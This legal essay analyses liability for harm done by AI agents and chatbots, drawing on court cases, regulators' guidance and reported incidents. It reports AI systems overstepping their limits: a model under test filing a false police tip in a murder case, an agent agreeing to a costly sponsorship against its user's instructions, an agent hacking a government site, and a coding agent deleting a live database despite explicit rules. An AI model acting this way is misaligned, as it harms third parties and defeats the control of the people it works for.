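Pennsylvania gives speakers more protection from defamation claims than most states do. In *Pawlowski v. Smorto* (1991), its Superior Court gave absolute privilege to statements made to persuade officials to bring criminal charges. But in *Schanne v. Addis* (2015), the state's Supreme Court denied that privilege to a former student who had accused her teacher, because she spoke before any proceedings began and did not intend to start any. Nobody at Anthropic intended the police to charge anyone, so under *Schanne* the company probably would not have absolute privilege for its model's tip.

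It is less clear how a qualified privilege would apply. Anthropic could argue that the neighbour cannot defeat the privilege, because he would have to prove somebody's knowledge, recklessness or bad motive, and nobody at the company knew that the statement existed. The neighbour could answer that the privilege never arose. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, it depends on circumstances that produce a correct or reasonable belief that the public interest requires telling the authorities, and no person at Anthropic formed such a belief.

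The neighbour's argument is stronger. The law tolerates some false reports so that real witnesses will come forward, and a model that has seen nothing has no evidence to offer. But a court might hesitate to accept that argument if an AI agent had passed on a genuine suspicion. For example, if the workshop owner's mail agent used her old e-mail as grounds for telling the police that the driver had stolen wood, she could say that she had wondered about the theft herself. No court is known to have decided whether the privilege protects a deployer that did not know its software was making a report.

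### One company in both roles

If the privilege did not apply, the neighbour would ordinarily have to prove only negligence, because he would be a private figure. He would not have to work out which company to sue, because Anthropic built the model, wrote the instructions, arranged for pages to be selected at random and kept the logs. If another business that buys Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic had run the same test, it could have blamed the model for making things up, and Anthropic could have blamed the test.

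The combined role also made the tip traceable. The form contained no name, and the police did not know that software had filled it in until Anthropic told them. MJ Rathbun's deployer, by contrast, came forward only anonymously. But most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from Anthropic. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure and said it showed the need for independent verification.

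Walters lost on negligence because he could not identify what a careful company would have done differently. The neighbour could argue that a careful company would have run the test on copies of web pages, had software hold back each form before it was sent, or told the model not to submit forms. Anthropic has accepted part of this criticism. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that the company thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits more clearly, but that instructions alone are not enough because people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

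Anthropic has also built tools that blocked every case in its report when the company tested them. American rules of evidence generally prevent a claimant from using later improvements like these to prove earlier carelessness. But if Anthropic denied that a precaution was practical, the neighbour could still use the tools to show that it was.

In its defence, Anthropic could point to the prohibitions it gave the model. A sensible human assistant would probably have understood the ban on "anything destructive" to include a false witness statement in a murder case. But the company was testing a model, so it had less reason to assume the model would understand the phrase that way. It was also foreseeable that a model filling in forms on random live pages would eventually send false information to someone who might act on it, even if nobody could have predicted a murder inquiry.

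The city would have a weaker claim than the neighbour, even if detectives had wasted time on the tip. Many American courts do not let a public authority recover the ordinary cost of its emergency or police services from the person who made them necessary, unless a statute allows it.

### The Super Intelligence Force's notice

On the evening of 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. According to Stanciuc, the notice warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action would not be tolerated either. Gold says the visa applications prompted the notice, while Stanciuc connects it with Anthropic's disclosure of the police tip.

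Daws (2026) explains in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the White House created the Force to carry out its Accord on Super Intelligence with six leading AI developers. Under the plan, the companies may be allowed to set up a body to regulate themselves.

The notice probably does not bind anyone by itself. A White House body can impose a duty on private companies only if a statute authorizes it or the companies agree. *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), from the news site AiSeek, calls the reporting requirement mandatory but reports that the administration has not specified any penalties or enforcement process. The six developers may have less freedom to ignore the requirement if they promised in the accord to report incidents, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public about their practices.

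The notice could still influence a negligence case. A claimant could cite it as evidence of what a reasonable developer does after an incident, and a company that kept quiet for months would have trouble explaining why it ignored a public warning from the White House. The notice would not help prove that the July test was careless, because it came later and concerns what companies do after an incident.

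More formal requirements may follow. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported on 16 October that the Force had begun work, and members of Congress have proposed bills on developers' liability. For now, the administration prefers to rely on lawsuits under existing law. In such a lawsuit, the neighbour would have to prove negligence and overcome any privilege. A duty to report incidents to the government would not by itself give him a right to compensation.

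## Air Canada's chatbot and other agents that gave wrong advice or made unapproved promises

Nobody acted on the false tip in Philadelphia. When people lose money by acting on what a company's software told them, they usually claim negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the company carelessly gave them false information. They may also argue that the software made a promise that binds the company as a contract. The two leading rulings, from Canada and China, concern chatbots and reached opposite results. An AI agent has already negotiated a deal its user, an entrepreneur in San Francisco, did not want, but no court has yet ruled on such a case.

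### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the reduction within the week. After months of e-mails an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

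In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The argument would have been weak even if Moffatt had spoken to a human, since employers are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers at work.

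Rivers replied that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He did not need agency law or vicarious liability, because the statement was Air Canada's own. The Munich court later held, similarly, that AI Overviews were Google's own statements.

### The five elements of negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, never used the term "negligent misrepresentation", but Rivers treated the complaint as that claim. The claim required a duty of care, which he found in the relationship between a business and its customer. It also required an untrue or misleading statement, and the airline's web page showed that the chatbot's answer was wrong.

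Moffatt also had to show that Air Canada had been careless, which is the point the decision explains least. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but did not say what reasonable care would have involved. Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI because he failed to prove what reasonable care required. Air Canada made the finding easier by offering no evidence about how the chatbot worked or how anyone checked it. It argued only that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, and could not explain why customers should trust one page over another.

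That answer also settled whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. The last element was loss, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare. He awarded CA$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement price. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to CA$812.02. Two $10 errors in his arithmetic seem to have reduced the award by $20.

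American law has similar requirements. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a proposal for dividing liability between users and developers of AI agents, lists them as false information supplied in the course of business to guide others, a lack of reasonable care, justifiable reliance and a resulting loss. The claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone knew the information was false, so the fact that nobody told the agent to give it is less of an obstacle than it is to proving actual malice.

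It isn't clear whether the chatbot gave its wrong answer without being told to. Moffatt used it about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer-service chatbots still gave fixed replies that employees had written. If this one did, someone at Air Canada may have typed the wrong rule. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, but the tribunal did not say whether this chatbot was pre-programmed.

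### How much weight the decision carries

Lawyers around the world cite *Moffatt*, but it does not bind any court or even the tribunal that decided it. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, under rules that let him accept evidence a court would exclude. An employee represented Air Canada. The airline relied partly on terms in its tariff, the contract governing its fares, but did not produce them. A better-prepared company might have a contractual defence that Rivers did not have to consider.

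The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the Air Canada ruling a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially, and Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. A court could still find its central point persuasive, because it is hard to see why a business should answer for its web pages but not for its chatbot. The decision is much weaker authority on what counts as careless. Misleading customers may also break consumer-protection rules, which regulators enforce separately.

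### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about applying to a college in Yunnan, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay* reports that the chatbot then promised to pay Liang 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong and recommended that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It conceded the mistake only after Liang supplied the college's official admissions information.

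Liang did sue there, for 9,999 yuan, and lost in December 2025. Neither side appealed. The most detailed accounts are a report by the Chinese judiciary's newspaper, reprinted as 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), and an analysis by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, published as CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The firm noted in February 2026 that the judgment was not public.

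The court gave four reasons why the promise was not the company's. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be anyone's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the model to set or convey an intention to pay. Social attitudes and business customs did not yet make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise. Finally, the company had never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output.

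The AI's lack of legal personality is not enough to justify the result, because a vending machine also lacks it and its owner is still bound by the sale. The other three reasons matter more, and they depend on what this company did and how a sensible user would have understood it. The lack of an instruction helped the company here, because nobody there had decided to offer compensation. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports a similar episode in which a chatbot offered a security guard 100,000 yuan for his poetry and proposed a date for signing, but no contract followed.

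Liang also argued that the false information had harmed him. The court refused to apply strict product liability, partly because it regarded the chatbot as a service and partly because the company had limited ability to foresee or control individual answers. Liang therefore had to prove fault. The court held that the company had to review strictly for illegal content, warn users conspicuously that answers might be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods of improving accuracy, but that it did not have to guarantee that every answer was correct.

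The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen. 浙江法治报 (2026), carrying a Xinhua news agency report, quotes one as telling users that the content was for reference only and to check it carefully. The company also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents before composing an answer. That was enough to show reasonable care, although it had evidently not worked for Liang. He said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money on checking the facts and suing, but he gave no evidence of a loss. The court also found that the invented campus had not affected his decision.

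The duty on illegal content could be more useful to victims of defamation. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, reads the judgment to mean that a provider is automatically at fault if its model generates content that the law prohibits. Liang's case did not test whether a false accusation against a private person counts as prohibited content.

### Why Moffatt won and Liang lost

The most obvious difference is that Moffatt believed the chatbot and bought tickets, while Liang spotted the error and argued with it. But proving a loss would not have won Liang's case, because the court also found that the company had taken reasonable care. The subject of the answers probably matters more. Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's own refund rule, and the airline could have checked a few dozen likely answers against that rule in an afternoon. The Chinese company offered a general-purpose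 chatbot to people who might ask about any college in the country, or about anything else.

The Chinese provider also showed the court its warnings and technical measures, whereas Air Canada produced no evidence about its chatbot, and the decision against it mentions no warning. Customers have good reason to think that an airline's chatbot can explain the airline's fares, but much less reason to think that a general chatbot can commit its developer to paying 100,000 yuan.

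The tribunal's award reduced Moffatt's price to what the chatbot had said it would be, which had nearly the same effect as enforcing a promise, although Moffatt had not asked for that. Liang tried to enforce a promise directly. A Chinese court might well decide differently if a shop's own service chatbot promised a refund, because a shop that lets software handle refunds has arguably indicated that it will honour the results. Lawyers whom Xinhua interviewed likewise stressed that Liang had used a general-purpose app and suffered no clear loss.

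If the workshop owner's mail agent tells a customer that late deliveries are free, her position is much closer to Air Canada's than to the Chinese provider's, because the message comes from her business and concerns her own prices. If the customer orders a table because of that promise, the owner will find it hard to argue that she never approved it. The company that built the model would have a better defence, since it didn't know her delivery terms.

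### The sponsorship at Davos

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a very small start-up in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that while he slept, the agent searched for people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated at length with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had obtained a speaking place, but it had also agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which he could not pay.

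The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend. No lawsuit has been reported. Swiss law might well govern a dispute over the sponsorship, but American law illustrates the difficulties.

Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Minnesota enacted section 14 of the act as *Minnesota Statutes, Sec. 325L.14* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025), under which two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent and a person can also form one, which is closer to Heyneman's case. He therefore could not escape the sponsorship merely because he was asleep.

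Section 14 provides only that a contract *may* be formed in this way. It leaves the terms to other law and does not specify whether a particular exchange of messages amounts to an agreement. The Act also lets individuals withdraw from some errors they make while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as typing the wrong quantity into a shop's ordering system. That rule would not help Heyneman, whose own agent made the error.

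UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template for national legislation from the United Nations' trade law commission, is more explicit about unexpected outcomes. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and UNCITRAL adds that an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. The article does not affect other rules on the legal consequences of attribution. The Model Law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Businesses could also settle attribution in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms for this purpose, though the European Law Institute had not approved them as of May 2026.

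### What the businessman should have known

Whether the sponsorship bound Heyneman depends largely on whom the businessman thought he was texting. American courts generally judge an agreement by what the other side could reasonably understand from the words. If the messages read as though Heyneman had typed them, the businessman had no reason to ask whether anyone else had authority to act for Heyneman, and an acceptance in those messages would probably count as Heyneman's own.

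If the agent had introduced itself as software, the businessman would have had more reason to ask what Heyneman had approved. A court might then borrow the test for apparent authority, which requires that Heyneman did something to make the businessman believe the agent could commit him. Heyneman gave the agent a task and a means of sending messages, but authority to arrange a meeting does not necessarily include authority to spend $31,000. In the *CSX* case, a company e-mail address was not enough to support the sale of railcars, and an account that sends texts is no better evidence of authority.

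The businessman could cite *Kidd*, where a record company's representative promised singers fees on terms that were normal in the trade. If organisers around Davos commonly sell speaking places together with sponsorships, a request to negotiate a place might reasonably seem to include the price. The start-up's size weakens his case if he knew of it, and he could also have asked Heyneman to confirm by phone or sign a form. On the reported facts, Heyneman has the better argument if the agent disclosed that it was an AI, and quite a weak one if it did not.

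Heyneman might instead plead mistake. An American court can release a party from a contract if that party was mistaken about a basic assumption, the other side had reason to know of the mistake, and the mistaken party did not bear the risk of it. The businessman would argue that Heyneman took that risk by letting software negotiate for him while he slept.

Paying to attend probably did not count as accepting the sponsorship, because Heyneman had already told the organisers that he couldn't afford it. Using the speaking slot or letting them print his company's logo would have been much riskier.

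A human assistant who exceeded their authority would normally have to compensate the businessman if the deal failed for that reason, because people who negotiate for others implicitly guarantee that they have the authority to do so. Software gives no such guarantee and has no money. The loss would fall on Heyneman if he was bound by the deal and on the businessman if he was not, and whoever bore it would have to absorb it or try to recover it from the developer.

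Yao thinks that a general request for a speaking slot or meetings should not authorise a five-figure commitment, and would consider holding the developer or deployer liable if the software had no spending limit or confirmation step. Heyneman's share of the fault would grow if he had knowingly given the agent blanket power to make contracts. Yao bases this partly on a comparison with independent contractors, whose clients are generally not liable for their torts. That comparison is of limited use against the businessman, because an independent contractor can still have the power to make contracts for a client. A literary agent, for example, is often an independent contractor, and can bind an author to a publishing contract if the author has given them that power.

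Yao's suggestion works better for the dispute between Heyneman and the developer. The agent ran on Tasklet, a product of the start-up Shortwave. Shortwave's founder, Andrew Lee, told The New York Times that a bot might draft any number of e-mails but should not send one "without checking with you first". A claimant could quote this to show that a confirmation step was practical. It could help Heyneman if Tasklet sent messages without approval by default, because the criticism would then apply to Shortwave. If he had switched approval off, it would apply to him.

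### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

The businessman was human, so a court could ask what he knew. When software negotiates for the party supposed to have noticed the mistake, the court has to decide whose knowledge counts. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned automated cryptocurrency trading.

In April 2017 Quoine, which ran an exchange, changed some passwords but forgot to make a related change to its own trading program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, and orders on Quoine's platform dried up. B2C2, a trading firm, used software that needed a price to work from even when the market was empty, so Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, had programmed in a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether. When the platform's automatic system began closing the positions of two customers who had traded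 with borrowed ether, it bought ether from B2C2 at roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin in 13 trades.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore common law, *Algorithmic Contracts* explains, one side's mistake voids a contract only if the other side actually knew of it. But computers acted for both sides, and no human at either firm had looked at the trades before they happened.

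The court considered what Boonen knew from the time he programmed the software until the contract was made. His software was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output, so it could do only what he had programmed it to do. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* says the test is whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and had acted to take advantage of that. Asia Law Network reports that the court found B2C2 had no actual knowledge of a mistake. The court also thought that the customers had misunderstood how the platform worked, not what the contracts said. Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract.

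Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that four judges formed the majority. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Because the trades were made at 250 times the market price, such a trader would have suspected a serious error at once.

The majority's approach is hard to apply to an AI agent. Boonen wrote the program, chose the fallback price and helped run the firm that used it, so he was in effect both developer and deployer. Shortwave's engineers built an agent for customers they had never met, and knew nothing about Davos sponsorships. Heyneman wrote a short instruction and did not program anything in the ordinary sense. Neither he nor the engineers could have listed the agent's possible replies in advance, because an AI model's responses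 are not fixed the way B2C2's prices were. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose state of mind should matter in such a case, which *Quoine* does not resolve.

The deployer is usually the better candidate, since it knows what it wants to buy or sell and can see the results. Suppose the workshop owner's agent sells a set of chairs at a hundred times the usual price to another firm's malfunctioning purchasing agent. If she sees the first order and leaves the agent running, she has reason to know that the next buyer is mistaken too, and her discovery would fall within the period the Singapore court examined. If she sees nothing until all the orders are complete, it may be that no one had guilty knowledge under the majority's test. Mance's test would still depend on what she would have thought if someone had shown her the price.

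## Workday, and firms whose agents break rules on hiring, selling and finance

The result in *Quoine* depended on what one programmer knew, but many rules that bind businesses apply regardless of what anyone knew, so a firm can break them through software that nobody told to break them. The leading American example is *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court for the Northern District of California about Workday's software, which screens job applicants by scoring and sorting their applications. The software is not clearly an AI agent, and no court has yet decided whether it discriminated against anyone.

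### Rejections in the middle of the night

Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff and recruitment. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination lawsuit over Workday's AI hiring tools can proceed as class action*. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success. JCA's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism* reports that some rejections arrived within minutes or hours, including overnight, which Mobley cited as evidence that software had made the decision. The timing is suggestive, but a simple filter, such as one that excludes anyone without a required licence, can also reject people instantly.

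Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. He alleges that its tools disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability. According to Midpage's summary of one of the rulings, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he blames flawed training data and the employers' own biases, and some employers could switch features on or off. Workday answered that only employers make hiring decisions. Mobley does not claim that Workday was or would have become his employer (Law and the Workplace, *AI bias lawsuit against Workday reaches next stage*, 2025), so he needed another way to bring the company under the discrimination statutes.

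### The company as the employer's agent

Mobley found a legal basis for suing Workday in the statutes' definition of an employer, which includes an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants at the first stage. Lin rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it found workers for employers.

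A company that sells spreadsheets does not become an employer's agent when a manager uses one to sort applicants, because the manager still makes the choice. Mobley alleged that Workday's software went beyond applying the employers' criteria by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Lin thought it made no difference that Workday did this through software, writing that distinguishing between human and software decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

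The legal agent in this ruling is Workday, the company. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the screening tool itself as the employers' agent, which is a common misreading. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes a claim that the vendor acted as the agent. That reading is compatible with DeMott's view that software is only an instrument, in this case one that Workday used.

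Agency law usually helps a victim reach the principal, but here it makes the agent directly liable. Employers that used the tools could also face claims, and would find it hard to argue that they had handed the decision to a vendor.

How the ruling applies to the developer of a general AI model is less clear. Suppose an employer builds its own recruiting agent on a model it rents from OpenAI, writes the instructions and connects it to the applications. The employer could say that it delegated screening to OpenAI, but OpenAI may not even know that anyone is using its model to hire. In that respect OpenAI looks more like the spreadsheet company, although its model would be ranking the people. *Mobley* does not settle this, and because its reasoning depends on statutes that mention agents, a victim of defamation could not easily use it.

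### Discrimination without an instruction

Mobley does not have to show that Workday wanted to exclude older people. Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let him pursue disparate impact, a theory that covers neutral-looking practices with a disproportionate effect on a protected group.

Suppose an employer tells a recruiting agent to find people who are likely to stay for ten years. The agent finds that past employees who stayed were mostly recent graduates when they joined, so it starts to favour recent graduates. It recommends 30% of the applicants under 40 and 10% of those over 40. The employer never mentioned age, which would probably defeat a claim that it intended to discriminate, but the older applicants could still base a claim on the difference in recommendation rates. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, the employer would then have to prove that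 it had relied on a reasonable factor other than age. It would have to defend graduation dates as a way of predicting who stays, and showing that the agent had chosen the factor on its own would not be enough.

### The collective action and the rulings of 2026

On 16 May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claim. People have to opt in to the action, in which Mobley and four other plaintiffs represent applicants aged 40 and over (Holland & Knight, 2025). The proposed group covers everyone of that age who was denied a recommendation through the platform from 24 September 2020 onwards (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*).

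Workday objected that it might have to notify hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied, in effect, that an accusation of widespread discrimination naturally affects a lot of people. She held that the same evidence could show whether the system disadvantages people over 40, however much weight a particular employer gave its recommendations. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday may still argue after discovery that the applicants are too different to sue together. That is a fair point, because two employers with different features switched on may have used quite different software. The deadline for joining the suit was 7 March 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software*.

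In January 2026 Workday tried to end the age claim by arguing that the federal age statute protects existing employees, but not applicants, from disparate impact, as two federal appeal courts had held. It also argued that a 2017 decision in favour of applicants, from Lin's own court, no longer held after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Lin rejected both arguments, HR Dive reports.

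In July she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday can still raise it after a final judgment. If it wins then, the federal age claim will fail for everyone in the collective, even if the software did favor younger people.

The plaintiffs can also bring claims under California's employment discrimination law. Lin allowed these claims in June even for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the misconduct from its California headquarters (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). Federal agencies are unlikely to help, since President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, but the order does not prevent private claims like Mobley's.

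### Duties that fall on the firm itself

Regulation often works like disparate impact. A typical rule forbids a business to mislead consumers or requires it to keep certain records, and the regulator looks at what the business did. The regulator does not need to find an employee who committed a wrong for which the business is vicariously liable. The lack of vicarious liability for software therefore matters much less here than when an injured stranger sues.

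Under some rules, it still matters that a firm didn't tell its agent to break them. A ban on false prices may require only that a price was false, so a firm whose agent posted one unasked has hardly any defence, though it may pay a smaller penalty. A duty to supervise staff usually requires reasonable care. Hacking laws are an exception that helps defendants. They usually require intent, so a firm whose agent broke into a database unasked has a real defence. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly equipped for AI agents.

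### The British guidance on AI agents

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026. The guidance covers software that answers customers, processes refunds, recommends products or runs marketing campaigns. It tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

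The CMA's comparison with an employee is compatible with the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's conclusion that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool. Consumer law imposes the duty directly on the business, so the CMA can describe how far that responsibility goes without having to treat the software as a member of staff.

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and may have to compensate customers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now impose these fines without going to court. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) confirms that these powers cover an AI agent's conduct just as they cover a human's.

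The workshop owner's mail agent may have broken this law when it sent out her draft about an autumn sale. If the draft offered 20% off every table and she had since dropped the idea, customers received false information about a price. The test is whether that information was likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and deciding to visit the shop could be enough. It doesn't matter that she was away and had asked the agent only to answer her mail. The CMA would be very unlikely to pursue one furniture workshop, but it might pursue a retailer that did the same to two million customers.

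In its guidance, the CMA expects a business to test the agent before using it and to give it the data it needs to respect customers' rights. The business should tell customers that they are dealing with software if knowing this might affect their decisions. Someone with suitable experience should regularly review what the agent tells people. When something goes wrong, the business should act quickly, for example by changing the agent's instructions, and even more quickly if the agent reaches many people or vulnerable customers.

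The CMA also wants "a human in the loop", but its examples don't require a person to approve every message. For an agent that handles refunds, the CMA calls for regular reviews of exchanges with customers, which a firm could presumably do by checking samples. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out that the guidance is not legally binding, so it can't give a business certainty on this. A court would apply the statute, but a firm that had ignored the guidance would have trouble persuading anyone that it had been careful.

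A trader's care matters most if the authorities prosecute, which they can do for many misleading practices. The 2024 Act gives a defence to a trader who took all reasonable precautions and can blame a mistake, an accident or another person's default. A retailer could try to blame the company that supplied its agent, but it would also have to show that it had itself tested and monitored the agent. A customer who loses money, as Jake Moffatt did on his air fare, can bring a claim whatever the authorities decide.

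### Ferguson and the man with the hammer

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5, a broad federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, the interviewer asked FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson about an OpenAI agent that hacked a government health website in Australia. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Ferguson promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman. He rejected the idea that agents have wills of their own and break loose, and placed responsibility on "the man who wielded the hammer".

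Ferguson's main argument was that, in many cases, AI companies had announced that an agent had escaped their control, and audit trails then showed that somebody had instructed it to do what it did. If he is right, those are not cases of an agent acting without being told to.

Other logs will be less clear. The log of the Philadelphia police tip would contain an instruction to invent a task and carry it out on a web page, but no instruction to lie about a killing. Whether Anthropic "told" the model to do it depends on how broadly one describes the instruction. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, gives a harder example from April 2026, when a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's live database in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules the company had given it, but it had also found an access token that allowed the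 deletion, and the system didn't require confirmation. Brinsa concludes that the damage an agent can do usually depends on its access, whatever its instructions.

The FTC can win a case about false statements without proving that anyone meant to mislead. A statement is deceptive under Section 5 if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Knowledge matters more for civil penalties. The FTC generally cannot obtain one for a first breach of Section 5 alone, and a penalty for breaking one of its specific rules requires actual knowledge or circumstances from which a court can fairly infer it. A company whose agent made one false claim without being told to is therefore more likely to face an order to stop than a large fine.

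Ferguson has been more cautious about companies that only supply the tool. Under its previous leadership, the FTC had acted against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate consumer reviews. Ferguson (2024) opposed the case in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, arguing that a supplier whose product has lawful uses should be liable for a customer's deception only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the customer would do. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, partly because nobody had alleged that Rytr itself created deceptive material (Holland & Knight, 2026).

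That reason may not protect the developer of an AI agent as well. Rytr's customers asked for the reviews, but when an agent makes up a claim that the developer's customer never requested, it is harder to say that the customer was the one deceiving people. The developer would still argue that it knew nothing about this customer or this claim. The FTC has not said which argument it would accept.

Ferguson's remarks are also not law. No rule or judgment adopts them, as Brinsa notes, and a later chairman could take another view. Zweifel-Keegan still thinks that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a federal standard in practice, under which companies will need logs showing who authorised a task, with what permissions and limits. That goes further than anything Ferguson has required, but the advice is sensible because a company without logs cannot show that it gave a harmless instruction.

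The FTC is testing his position. On 30 September a senior official said it would demand information and testimony from AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, and from METR, a research group that had investigated incidents for both. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls this the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. Curi (2026) reported on 15 October, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had received subpoenas. No charges have followed so far. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety, according to Blycha and colleagues. That claim concerns the company's own decisions and statements, so OpenAI can't answer it simply by pointing out that nobody ordered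 the attacks.

### FINRA's rules for brokers

Financial regulators specify in more detail what a firm must do to keep its communications honest. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Its Rule 2210 governs what firms tell the public. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system, including written procedures, reasonably designed to keep its business within the law.

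In June 2024, FINRA reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that its rules are technologically neutral and apply to generative AI, whether a firm builds the tool or buys it. FINRA also says in its published answers on Rule 2210 that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI tool writes them.

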